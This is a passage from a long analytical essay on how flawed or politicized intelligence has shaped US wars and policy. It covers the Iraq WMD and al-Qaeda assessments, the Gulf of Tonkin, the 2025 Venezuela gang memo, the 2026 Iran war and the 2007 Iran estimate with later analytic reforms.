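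Tenet called the Pentagon staff's briefing "useful," but later told investigators that he had only wanted to end the meeting politely. He arranged for the staff to meet the agencies' analysts on August 20. The CIA made small changes to a report it was writing and offered to add footnotes setting out the remaining disagreements. The Pentagon staff declined, saying they worked for a policy office and it was not their place to write dissents in an intelligence report. Four weeks later they briefed the White House without mentioning what the analysts had disputed. Tenet apparently did not learn of that briefing for about two years.

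Analysts had already seen these reports and explained what was wrong with the Pentagon's reading, which does not happen in the simplest kind of stovepiping. Pentagon staff then presented that reading to the White House without the analysts' objections.

### The Inspector General and Feith

Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, presented his findings on February 9, 2007, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). His staff had interviewed 72 people. He found that the policy office had "developed, produced, and then disseminated alternative intelligence assessments," which was lawful and authorized but "inappropriate." He argued that people who brief leaders on a disputed question should tell them about the dispute. He did not try to decide who was right about al-Qaeda.

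The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal* reported that Feith called the finding "bizarre." A few days later, he argued in *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA* that CIA analysts had been leaving out reports that conflicted with their theory, and that his staff had only urged them to stop. "Of course it was at variance!" he wrote of the briefing. "It was a critique." His office added that Hadley and Libby already received the CIA's assessments and could not have mistaken a Pentagon draft for one.

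Feith had a good argument for letting policy officials question intelligence. If they had pressed the CIA as hard about the aluminum tubes, they might have learned about the rocket. He was less convincing when he called the briefing just a critique, since it had a slide headed "Findings." Wolfowitz had written that the goal was for the two sides to "scrub one another's arguments," but nobody from the CIA was present when the staff briefed the White House. The staff had also removed the slide criticizing the agencies from the version they showed Tenet, who was best placed to answer it. The office said the slide's tone might have distracted from the substance.

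Gimble's case also had a gap, because his staff had not interviewed Hadley and he could not say whether Hadley had known about the analysts' objections. Hadley followed the subject closely and probably knew that the CIA doubted the Prague meeting had happened. He was less likely to know that the DIA had rejected more than half of the points behind the briefing.

In November 2003 someone leaked a secret memo from Feith's office on Iraq and al-Qaeda to the *Weekly Standard*, and Cheney called the resulting article the "best source" on the subject.

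### Pressure or shared belief

The inquiries and their critics often addressed different questions. The inquiries of 2004 and 2005 mainly examined why the agencies were wrong about weapons. The Senate committee postponed the question of how officials had used the intelligence. The commission had no authority to study that question, so some readers doubted its conclusions from the start (Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*).

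The Senate committee returned to the postponed question in 2008. It found that the intelligence generally supported officials' statements about weapons, though officials often left out the agencies' doubts. The intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. The committee's Republican minority attacked the report, and the main defense of the administration was that the agencies themselves had been wrong, according to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. That defense is reasonable for the statements about weapons but not for those about al-Qaeda, because the agencies had been mostly right about al-Qaeda.

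Pillar makes the broader charge that the administration disregarded the agencies' expertise and picked unrepresentative raw intelligence for its public case, according to *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), beSpacific's summary of his article. He did not think this had caused the main errors about weapons. The political scientist Joshua Rovner thinks politics also affected the estimates, and he emphasizes the pressure created by public commitments. Leaders who have told a doubtful public that a threat is certain have "strong incentives" to make the intelligence agree with them, according to *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*.

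Jervis thought most of the error came from assumptions nearly everyone shared. Iraq had hidden weapons before and was still obstructing inspectors, and nobody could think of a good reason for it to do so if it had nothing left to hide.

Foreign intelligence services offer one way to test these explanations. If White House pressure had produced the belief in Iraqi weapons, services whose governments opposed the war should have reached a different conclusion, but they mostly did not. French and German intelligence also thought Iraq probably had some banned weapons or programs. Their agreement is poor evidence that the weapons existed, because the services traded reports and several had relied on Curveball. The French president, Jacques Chirac, told the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, that intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other." But beliefs the services took from each other can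 still explain the error without White House pressure, so this test favors Jervis's explanation.

It explains only the basic belief, not why US agencies became so much more certain in 2002. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers. The tubes and Curveball's reports account for some of the change, but neither became stronger evidence after 2001, so they don't explain why caveats disappeared.

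A second test is what happened once UN inspectors returned in late November 2002. By March they had found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear program, though they could not account for some of Iraq's old weapons, as the Arms Control Association points out. Suppose an analyst had begun with odds of 9 to 1 (90 percent) that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought that inspectors had an even chance of missing them. Finding nothing would then be half as likely if the weapons existed as if they did not:

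9/1 × 0.5 = 4.5/1, or about 82 percent

If the inspectors had only a 20 percent chance of missing the weapons, the probability that Iraq had them would fall to about 64 percent. A fair-minded analyst could therefore still have believed the weapons existed, but with less confidence. The agencies did not issue a revised estimate, and no senior official seems to have asked for one.

Shared assumptions could also explain this, since analysts who expected Iraq to hide its weapons would not be surprised when searches failed. But they do not explain why leaders showed so little interest in checking before they sent troops. Britain, whose government had also publicly committed itself, did not formally reassess its intelligence either. This fits Rovner's argument well, because by early 2003 a new, less confident estimate would have embarrassed both governments, and no one had much reason to request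 it.

Jervis accepted that there had been some "politicization late in the day." The writer Thomas Powers replied in the New York Review of Books that this "is when politicization counts." Powers is right about the decision to invade, because a reassessment in February could still have influenced it. But late pressure cannot explain beliefs that analysts had held for years. They would probably have been wrong about Iraq even under a president who did not want a war, though they might have included more caveats and rechecked their conclusions when the inspectors found nothing.

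### The Venezuela gang assessment

In March 2025, President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that allows the government to deport citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. He declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government, and used the law to send more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. His legal case depended partly on whether President Nicolás Maduro's government controlled the gang, which was a question for intelligence analysts.

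The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, judged in a memo on April 7 that Maduro's government tolerated conditions that helped the gang but was probably not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate there. The memo became public in May through a freedom-of-information request.

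Emails that came out later that month showed that Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked the council to rewrite the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president. His request is closer to a direct order than anything the inquiries found on Iraq. A supervisor may properly ask for more context, but Kent's stated reason was political. The council revised the text but kept its main conclusion.

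About a week after the memo's release, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials told reporters that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. She also moved the council out of CIA headquarters. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard (Aaron Lukas) Revokes Biden Era Assessments*, a post on a pro-administration blog, Sundance (2026) argues that CIA directors had used the council to manipulate assessments and that the move exposed its work to scrutiny. The council had answered to the Director of National Intelligence for two decades, though Sundance describes it as part of the CIA. In June 2026, according to Sundance, the director's office also revoked an earlier council assessment of the unexplained illnesses known as Havana syndrome.

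The administration has not published evidence that bias affected the Venezuela memo. The timing suggests the memo contributed to the dismissals, but Gabbard had promised before taking office to overhaul the agencies, so she might have replaced the council's leaders anyway.

The dismissals could influence other analysts whatever Gabbard's reasons were. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers that "silence is the only job security." *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (O'Neill, 2026), a former CIA official's view of the choice of Bill Pulte as acting director, suggests that the office may now have a more political function. Comparing drafts with published assessments and counting how often agencies dissent could test these claims, but most of those documents are secret.

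## Whether false intelligence causes wars or only justifies them

Knowing who was to blame for bad intelligence does not show whether it caused a war, because an honest mistake by analysts can start one and a politicized estimate can make no difference to a leader who has already decided. The claim that there would have been no war without the false intelligence combines three narrower claims: that the intelligence convinced the leader, that it won over a legislature or allies whose support the leader needed, and that it determined when the fighting began.

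The answer also depends on how one imagines the intelligence being different. Without Curveball's claims and the claims about aluminum tubes, US agencies would probably still have suspected Iraq of hiding weapons. If they had known that Iraq had none, President Bush would have needed a different reason to invade. People who disagree about whether false intelligence caused the Iraq war often have different changes in mind.

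### Vietnam

Hanyok found it hard to imagine the air strikes of August 5, 1964, happening without the signals intelligence, and he is probably right. Johnson ordered no strikes after the real attack of August 2, or that September, when NSA corrected a similar warning.

But the air strikes lasted only one day. Regular bombing of North Vietnam and the landing of Marine combat units began in March 1965, and in July Johnson announced that he was increasing US forces to 125,000. The historian Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that Johnson and his advisers chose this war when they could have negotiated a withdrawal. Allied governments and leading senators privately doubted that the war was worth fighting, but in Logevall's view Johnson feared that withdrawing would damage his own and his country's credibility. The main argument for sending troops in 1965 was that South Vietnam would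 otherwise collapse, and that argument did not depend on what had happened in the Gulf of Tonkin.

Johnson's responses to two later attacks support Logevall. On November 1, 1964, two days before the presidential election, guerrillas shelled the Bien Hoa air base and killed at least four Americans, but Johnson did not retaliate. On February 7, 1965, guerrillas killed eight Americans at Pleiku, and Johnson bombed the North within hours. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later compared such incidents to streetcars, because another would soon come along if you missed one. Both attacks were real, so Johnson would have had an occasion for war even if the imaginary one had never been reported.

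The false report probably mattered more to Congress. Officials had drafted a resolution by June, which critics often cite as proof that the August incident was a pretext. The draft shows that they wanted authority for a wider war, but they put it aside that month, partly because they expected a difficult debate without a new crisis. The reported attack on August 4 was such a crisis. Congress might have passed something similar after Pleiku, when Johnson had just won reelection by a landslide, but its members would then have been debating a war that was visibly about to grow. In August, many of them thought they were supporting a president who had answered an attack and wanted no wider war.

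The August strikes may also have contributed to the war by influencing Hanoi, which began sending regular army regiments south that autumn. If the bombing persuaded North Vietnamese leaders that a larger American war was coming, the misread signals indirectly helped cause that war. But Hanoi had already decided in December 1963 to increase its effort in the South, so the bombing may only have sped up the escalation.

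### Iraq

There is good evidence that Bush decided to invade Iraq before the agencies wrote the October 2002 estimate. In November 2001 he asked Rumsfeld to work on a war plan. Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, recalled that Condoleezza Rice told him in early July 2002 that the president had made up his mind. According to the minutes of a British meeting on July 23, the head of MI6 reported after talks in Washington that military action was "now seen as inevitable."

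This makes it unlikely that the estimate convinced Bush, but he could have been acting on an older mistake. US agencies had suspected for years that Iraq still had banned weapons, and the attacks of September 11 made Bush less willing to tolerate that possibility. If the suspected weapons were his main reason for war, a decision in July 2002 would still have depended on false intelligence.

Historians disagree about whether false intelligence caused the 2003 invasion of Iraq or only justified it. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into two schools. The security school thinks the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the country from Iraqi weapons and Iraq's links to terrorists, while the hegemony school thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. False intelligence supplied the motive for the war if the security school is right, and mostly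 the justification if the hegemony school is right.

Stieb also asks whether the administration's diplomacy in the fall and winter of 2002 was a real attempt to avoid war or a way to legitimize a decision it had already made. If the attempt was real, the false belief was especially damaging, because Iraq could not give up weapons it did not have.

Few records could settle the matter. Inkstick points out that the administration produced no options paper and held no National Security Council meeting on whether to invade. In a review quoted by Duck of Minerva, Fred Kaplan writes that Robert Draper's book on the decision found "no 'process' of any kind." Without a meeting at which Bush weighed the arguments, historians have to rely on what officials said and remembered.

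Wolfowitz told an interviewer in May 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons as the reason everyone could agree on. Critics took this as an admission that the weapons were a pretext. But he also named terrorism and Saddam's treatment of Iraqis as concerns, and said that the treatment of Iraqis alone did not justify risking American lives on that scale. His remarks suggest that the administration had several motives, and that without the weapons the others might not have been enough for war.

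The political scientist Frank Harvey argued that the Iraq war did not depend on Bush, because Al Gore would also have invaded if he had won the 2000 election. Harvey (2012) defended this counterfactual in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*. He noted that Clinton and Gore had bombed Iraq in 1998, and argued that after September 11 Gore would have faced criticism because UN inspectors had left Iraq while he was vice president. In his account, Gore would have gone to Congress and the UN and threatened force to get the inspectors back, as Bush did, and the same momentum would then have led to war.

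Richard Ned Lebow, who reviewed Harvey's book, objected that politicians often do not do what they say they would, and that public concern about Iraq came largely from the Bush administration's own campaign. Harvey replied that Democrats had warned of Iraqi weapons through three administrations. A skeptic at Duck of Minerva pointed out that Democrats were responding to a president who had put Iraq on the agenda, and found it hard to imagine Gore doing the same.

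Harvey's argument explains the return of inspectors better than it explains the invasion. By March 2003 the inspectors had found no stockpiles, and a president who wanted to wait could have let them continue working. In a September 2002 speech, Gore warned that attacking Iraq could damage the fight against terrorism, but he also said that Saddam had hidden chemical and biological weapons. He therefore shared the false belief without drawing Bush's conclusion from it.

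Harvey also imagined a different president with the same intelligence. To find out what the intelligence caused, one has to keep the president and change the intelligence. If he is right that any president would have gone to war, the widespread belief in Iraqi weapons becomes a more important cause and the individual false reports become less important, since Harvey argues that politicians did not need the claims about tubes and uranium to defend the policies that led toward war.

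The October 2002 votes give some idea of how much the weapons claims mattered to Congress. In the House, 81 Democrats voted to authorize force, but the resolution would have passed 215 to 214 even if all of them had voted no. In the Senate, 29 Democrats voted yes, and 18 more opponents could have blocked the resolution with a filibuster. It is plausible that 18 of those Democrats would have opposed it if the agencies had reported that Iraq was probably disarmed.

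Politicians' later statements support both views. John Kerry said in 2004 that he would still have voted to give the president authority to use force if he had known that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Hillary Clinton said in 2006 that, with that knowledge, there would not have been a vote and she would not have voted as she did. Both had presidential campaigns to consider. Karl Rove, Bush's political adviser, wrote in his 2010 memoir that he doubted the war would have happened without the weapons threat, because Congress was unlikely to have supported it. Rove blamed the intelligence, so this claim was convenient for him, but in making it he also conceded that the administration's central argument had been wrong.

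Even if Bush and Congress would each probably have gone ahead without the false belief, the war might still have been unlikely. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that Bush would have wanted to invade anyway, and, if he did, a 60 percent chance that he would have won the vote or gone to war without it:

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or 42 percent

The percentages are guesses, but the calculation shows why it is not enough to argue that each step would probably have happened anyway.

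Among US allies, the weapons claims mattered most to Britain. Tony Blair's government based its legal case on Iraq's failure to disarm, and its lawyers had advised that regime change was not a legal ground for war. Parliament approved the invasion by 412 votes to 149. Without the claims, Blair would have had great difficulty joining the invasion, but Rumsfeld said publicly a week before the vote that the United States could fight without British troops. Bush also went ahead with the invasion after the same claims failed to win a second UN resolution.

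A false report did affect when the Iraq War began. On March 19, 2003, the CIA told Bush that Saddam was at Dora Farms, an estate near Baghdad, and Bush ordered an attack on it ahead of the planned campaign. Saddam was apparently not there, and US troops later found no sign of the bunker that sources had described. But the ultimatum to Saddam had already expired and the troops were in place, so the war would have started within days anyway.

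### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, although US agencies' public judgments gave little support to the claim that Iran was an imminent nuclear threat. Israeli intelligence and secret American reports may have differed from those judgments, but the attack is the clearest recent case of a president going to war without his own analysts' backing.

In March 2025, Gabbard testified that the agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized one. When reporters reminded Trump of this in June, he answered, "She's wrong." Israel attacked Iran on June 13. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a weapon within a year, or even within a few months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike*. His claim and the agencies' judgment could both have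 been true, because Iran could have been able to build a weapon quickly without having decided to.

US aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, and Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the program. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), made with limited confidence, suggested that the strikes had set Iran back by only months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited CIA, Israeli and international reports that they had set it back by years, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. According to *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, the DIA's director later lost his job, apparently because his agency had contradicted the president.

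Trump's claim of success made the next attack harder to justify. On March 1, 2026, the White House said Iran had posed an "imminent nuclear threat" (Watkins, *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible'*). On March 18, Gabbard presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat review to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The review (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), her written testimony (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026), and her speech (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026) differ in how they describe Iran's nuclear work before the war.

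| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Annual review | Iran was "intending to try to recover from the devastation of its nuclear infrastructure" |
| Written testimony | Enrichment was "obliterated," with "no efforts since then to try to rebuild" it |
| Spoken testimony | Iran was "trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" |

Asked why she had left out the written passage, Gabbard said that time was running long. That does not explain why she read a different sentence on the same subject. The sentence she read closely follows the annual review but changes "intending to try" to "trying," so it describes something Iran was already doing rather than something it planned to do. All three versions could be accurate, since Iran might have been repairing other facilities without rebuilding its enrichment plants. But anyone who heard only the speech would have thought Iran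 more active than the written testimony indicated. Under questioning, she acknowledged that the written version reflected the agencies' assessment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026). She declined to say whether the nuclear threat had been imminent, saying that only the president could determine that. A specialist in intelligence analysis told Jacobson (2026), in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*, that such judgments were "absolutely" the agencies' responsibility.

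Joe Kent, who had tried to get the Venezuela assessment rewritten, had resigned the day before as head of the National Counterterrorism Center. Kim (2026) reported in *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat* that Kent wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation" and blamed the war on pressure from Israel and its American lobby. Kent had access to secret intelligence but published none of it, and his job was counterterrorism, not Iran's nuclear program. Trump denied that Israel had forced him to act.

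CIA Director John Ratcliffe told senators that he disagreed with Kent. NOTUS reported that he called Iran a "constant threat." ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026) reported that he also said Iran was an "immediate threat" at the time of the attack, citing a missile buildup during negotiations. A constant threat might justify a war in any year, so it doesn't explain why the United States attacked in February instead of continuing to negotiate. For that, the administration needed evidence that waiting had become more dangerous.

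The Trump administration gave at least two arguments for this besides the nuclear one. The president's press secretary said he had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran was going to attack first, from "many sources and factors" that she did not describe. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel had decided to strike and that Iran would then have retaliated against US forces, so Trump chose to join the attack. Rubio's argument fits the public evidence best. Ratcliffe testified that Iran had specific plans to hit US interests and energy sites in the region, and Iran did fire on American positions once the war began. But the danger Rubio described depended on an Israeli attack, which Trump could have tried to prevent.

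Trump had also reportedly heard strong arguments against the war. According to RUSI, Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical." The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* summarizes an August 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report based on people familiar with the meetings. They said Gabbard had warned Trump that killing Khamenei could bring a more hard-line government to power, that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas, and that US forces and allies could be attacked. Vice President JD Vance argued for negotiating first. Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military could manage any complications, and Trump sided with them.

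Officials have an obvious interest in claiming, six months into a costly war, that they gave such warnings. But Gabbard had testified in March that the agencies had long expected Iran to use the strait as leverage. The warnings also proved largely correct. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom the agencies consider more hard-line, succeeded him, and Iran disrupted shipping through the strait. An interim truce followed in June, but the 60 days set aside for nuclear talks ended on August 17 without a settlement, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026).

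O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, concludes that the failure at each stage was in the president's decisions, not the agencies' analysis. On the published evidence this seems right, but Trump may still have acted on a false belief. He seems to have expected a quick victory, partly because US forces had captured Venezuela's president so easily in January. If that expectation led him to attack, a false belief that his analysts had tried to correct helped cause the war.

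Accurate intelligence helped set the date of the attack. The CIA reportedly located Khamenei with "high fidelity" in the days before it, and RUSI describes this as decisive in the choice to strike immediately. In 2003, Bush had also moved up his opening strike because of a report on Saddam Hussein's location, but that report was wrong.

### How sure one can be with so few cases

The effect of false intelligence on timing is the easiest to establish, because orders and reports are dated. The strikes of August 5, 1964, are the strongest example. False intelligence probably also influenced Congress's votes on the Tonkin resolution and the Iraq authorization, though no one can show how either vote would have gone without it. The 1991 Gulf War vote was closer than either, but the evidence that Nayirah's testimony changed it is weaker.

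The hardest claim to prove is that false intelligence convinced a leader to start a war he would otherwise have avoided. It probably did not convince Johnson, whose 1965 decisions had other causes. The long-standing belief in Iraqi weapons may well have been necessary for Bush's decision to invade, but the particular reports from Curveball and about the tubes probably were not. Calling the Iraq intelligence a "pretext" is therefore too simple, even if Bush decided early.

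The Iran war shows that a president can attack without a supporting judgment from his intelligence agencies, or at least without one he is willing to publish. But it is weak evidence about what Bush would have done in 2003. Trump began with an air campaign, whereas Bush needed a more persuasive threat because he was asking Congress and the public to accept a ground invasion and an occupation.

These cases also cannot show how often false intelligence leads to war. Vietnam and Iraq are famous because the intelligence was wrong and a war followed. A fair count would include the false alarms that leaders ignored or officials corrected, such as the September 1964 incident in the Gulf of Tonkin, but governments have much less reason to investigate those or declassify the records. The wars also all involved the same government, whose officials and legislators remembered the earlier ones, so they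 are not independent cases.

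## The 2007 Iran estimate and the reforms after Iraq

After the failures over Iraq, Congress and the intelligence agencies rewrote the rules for checking sources and presenting judgments. The new rules had their first prominent test in November 2007, when a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran made it harder for President Bush to attack a second country that his government suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

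### Rules for particular mistakes

The 2004 law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence also required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and independent of politics. In 2007 ODNI issued Directive 203, on standards of analysis, and Directive 206, on citing sources. The current versions are *Analytic Standards* (2015, amended in 2023) and *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to January 22, 2015. The National Intelligence Council also changed how it prepares estimates.

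| Failure over Iraq | Rule that answers it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Readers could not tell how much depended on Curveball | Cite the source behind each judgment and describe its access, motives and possible bias | Directive 206 |
| "We judge that Iraq has" became "Iraq has" | Keep evidence, assumptions and judgments apart | Directive 203 |
| The CIA dismissed the rocket explanation for the tubes | Assess plausible alternatives and contrary evidence | Directive 203 |
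| Officials grew more certain without better evidence | Explain how and why a judgment differs from earlier ones | Directive 203 |
| Analysts used a known fabricator's report | Agencies that collected the intelligence formally review their sources | Estimate procedures |
| The key judgments left out the Energy Department's reasons | Display disagreements prominently and explain them | Estimate procedures |

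Some of these rules would have helped less than they seem to. Under Directive 206, analysts take their description of a secret source from the original report. If the collecting agency left out its doubts, as the DIA did with the Iraqi major its officer thought had been coached, the description will leave them out too. In an urgent crisis, analysts may send out an assessment without full sourcing and add it up to 30 days later, but President Johnson ordered the 1964 air strikes within hours. Agencies also remove the sourcing from anything they publish, so a reader of another white paper still could not trace its claims.

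Under Directive 203, analysts can report political pressure to a confidential ombuds. The ombuds works independently but reports to one of the director's deputies, which is awkward if the pressure comes from the director's own staff, as it did over the Venezuelan gang in 2025.

The reforms also depend on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which has been unstable. In June 2026 its acting director, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 staff in less than a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Critics said the president was dismantling much of what the government had built since 2001 (Myre, 2026, *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*). Jay Clayton, who became director in August, reportedly wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies (Palmer, 2026, *Secret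 Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*). ODNI's list of current policies, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both directives in April 2026, under a notice that all such policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction."

Directive 203 also defines the words that analysts use for probability. They must choose from one of two sets and should not mix them.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
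|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges are wide enough that new evidence could triple the odds of a war while analysts still called it "likely." A probability of 55 percent means odds of about 1.2 to 1, and 80 percent means 4 to 1.

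### New intelligence about Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In May 2005 the US agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, though they did not think its leaders were impossible to dissuade.

The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update that judgment. Members of Congress, some of whom feared that Bush was preparing for war, also requested an estimate in that year's defense authorization act. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a study that the CIA commissioned, reports that by early June 2007 the council had a nearly final draft that largely repeated the 2005 judgment. Thomas Fingar, the council's chairman, then delayed the estimate so that analysts could check new intelligence that had begun to arrive.

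The agencies have never published this intelligence. That December, *The New York Times* reported that the material included notes of discussions among Iranian military officials, some of whom complained about a decision to stop work on weapons.

The analysts worried that Iran had planted the information. A government with a secret weapons program would want its enemies to think the program had ended, so the notes were weak evidence until analysts had reason to believe the Iranians did not expect Americans to see them. The team compared the new material with older reports and reread those reports in light of it. They wrote an annex on other ways to interpret the evidence, and a separate ODNI staff reviewed the draft. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, recalled spending several afternoons telling Fingar and the lead author, Vann Van Diepen, to "prove it." The finished estimate was 140 pages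 long and had 1,500 source notes.

The agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international pressure after the exposure of its secret sites. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open. The Energy Department and the council were also only moderately confident that the halt covered the whole program. They cited gaps in the intelligence, whereas Energy's dissent in 2002 came without a reason.

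### The footnote and the first sentence

To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium and a device that can make it explode. Getting the material usually takes longer than building the device. Iran was still installing centrifuges at Natanz, in defiance of the UN Security Council. Iran said the centrifuges were for making reactor fuel, but the same machines can enrich uranium further for a bomb.

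A footnote to the estimate's first sentence defined Iran's "nuclear weapons program" as its work on weapon design and its secret uranium work. The definition left out Iran's declared enrichment, which worried Bush's government most. FPRI (2008) called the footnote a "bombshell." The agencies still thought Iran could probably make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, about the same dates as they had expected before. They had learned that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design, which takes less time than making the uranium.

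The key judgments began with the halt in weapons work, and the continuing enrichment did not appear until the third judgment. With the same findings, the estimate could have opened with "Iran is still enriching uranium and could have enough for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, although it stopped designing weapons in 2003." That opening would have alarmed many of the people who were reassured by the real one. Treverton also points out that the key judgments never explained that the supply of fissile material would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb.

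The agency heads put the halt first because Directive 203 told analysts to draw attention to changes. They also expected only experts to read the estimate. The Director of National Intelligence, Michael McConnell, had announced a policy of keeping key judgments secret, and the agency heads confirmed at their November 27 meeting that they would not release the ones in this estimate.

Bush overruled them within a week. He expected the finding to leak, and since the 2005 judgment was public, keeping its reversal secret would have looked like another manipulation of intelligence. The summary was accurate but misleading, yet his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, felt unable to rewrite it for the public because Congress would have compared the two versions, as it had with the Iraq white paper. Officials released it unchanged on December 3.

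### The effect on Bush's military option

In his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush complained that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger*, 2010). He wrote that he could not have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons program. The most important of those facilities was Natanz, which the footnote had excluded. In *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, Goodman and Bowen (2008) thought the finding had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future.

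Bush had other reasons not to attack Iran. He had asked the Pentagon to study a strike but described an attack as a last resort. According to AFP's *Bush sought military options on Iran* (2010), he also doubted that a strike would work and worried about its consequences in Iran and Iraq. The estimate gave him an explanation to offer allies who wanted him to be tougher. In his account, quoted by the Iran Times, he told Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah that the agencies had written it independently and said, "I am as angry about it as you are." The estimate made an attack harder to defend, but nobody can show that Bush would otherwise have ordered one.

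The estimate also complicated diplomacy. Iran's president called it a "great victory." A former US official told Michigan Public (2007) that Russia and China would now ask why they should punish Iran for a program the Americans did not think was active. Bush wrote that support for new sanctions faded, but the Security Council adopted another round in March 2008, with Russian and Chinese votes.

### Whether the agencies had overcorrected

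Bush wondered in his memoir whether the agencies had tried so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq that they underestimated Iran. The drafting history of the estimate is good evidence against this. In June 2007 the same people, who already had Iraq in mind, were about to tell him again that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons, and they changed their minds only after new intelligence arrived. They could still have accepted that intelligence too easily because it weakened the case for war, but they spent months checking it for signs of deception.

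John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, made a more effective criticism. He argued that the agencies had overstepped their role if they meant their first sentence to discourage a tougher policy, and had been careless if they had not foreseen its effect. Treverton found Bolton's tone overheated but thought he had a point about the order of the findings. Even a secret version was going to Congress, where members were bound to compare it with the 2005 judgment.

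The Stimson Center complained that specialists in weapons proliferation had written the estimate and had paid little attention to Iran's domestic politics. Henry Kissinger doubted that diplomatic pressure had caused the halt, and suggested that the US invasion of Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders. He dated the halt to February 2003, before the invasion, but the agencies dated it to several months after US troops reached Baghdad, which fits his theory better. If he was right, the estimate's claim that Iran responded to international scrutiny was too narrow, though its main finding could still be true.

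Fingar defended both the finding and the way the council had presented it. The estimate expressed more confidence than before that Iran had run a secret weapons program and lied about it, and it did not push back the date by which Iran could have enough uranium for a bomb. He had planned to emphasize both points to the press, but reporters mostly asked why the agencies had been wrong for two years. He also said that some officials in the administration and Congress had received the same warning, weeks earlier, that the judgment might change. Hadley remembered that the conclusions became final only a week before the release, and the White House would not have learned from the earlier warning how the first sentence would read.

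Later findings by IAEA inspectors mostly support the estimate. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some activities continued after that, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. In May 2025 it reported no credible indications of an ongoing secret program of the earlier kind. "Halted" was therefore a reasonable word for the organized program, but it did not fit all of the program's activities. The Energy Department and the council had recorded roughly this doubt.

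The IAEA's agreement is only partly independent confirmation. Its inspectors visited sites and interviewed Iranians, but they also relied on documents and intelligence from member states, including the United States.

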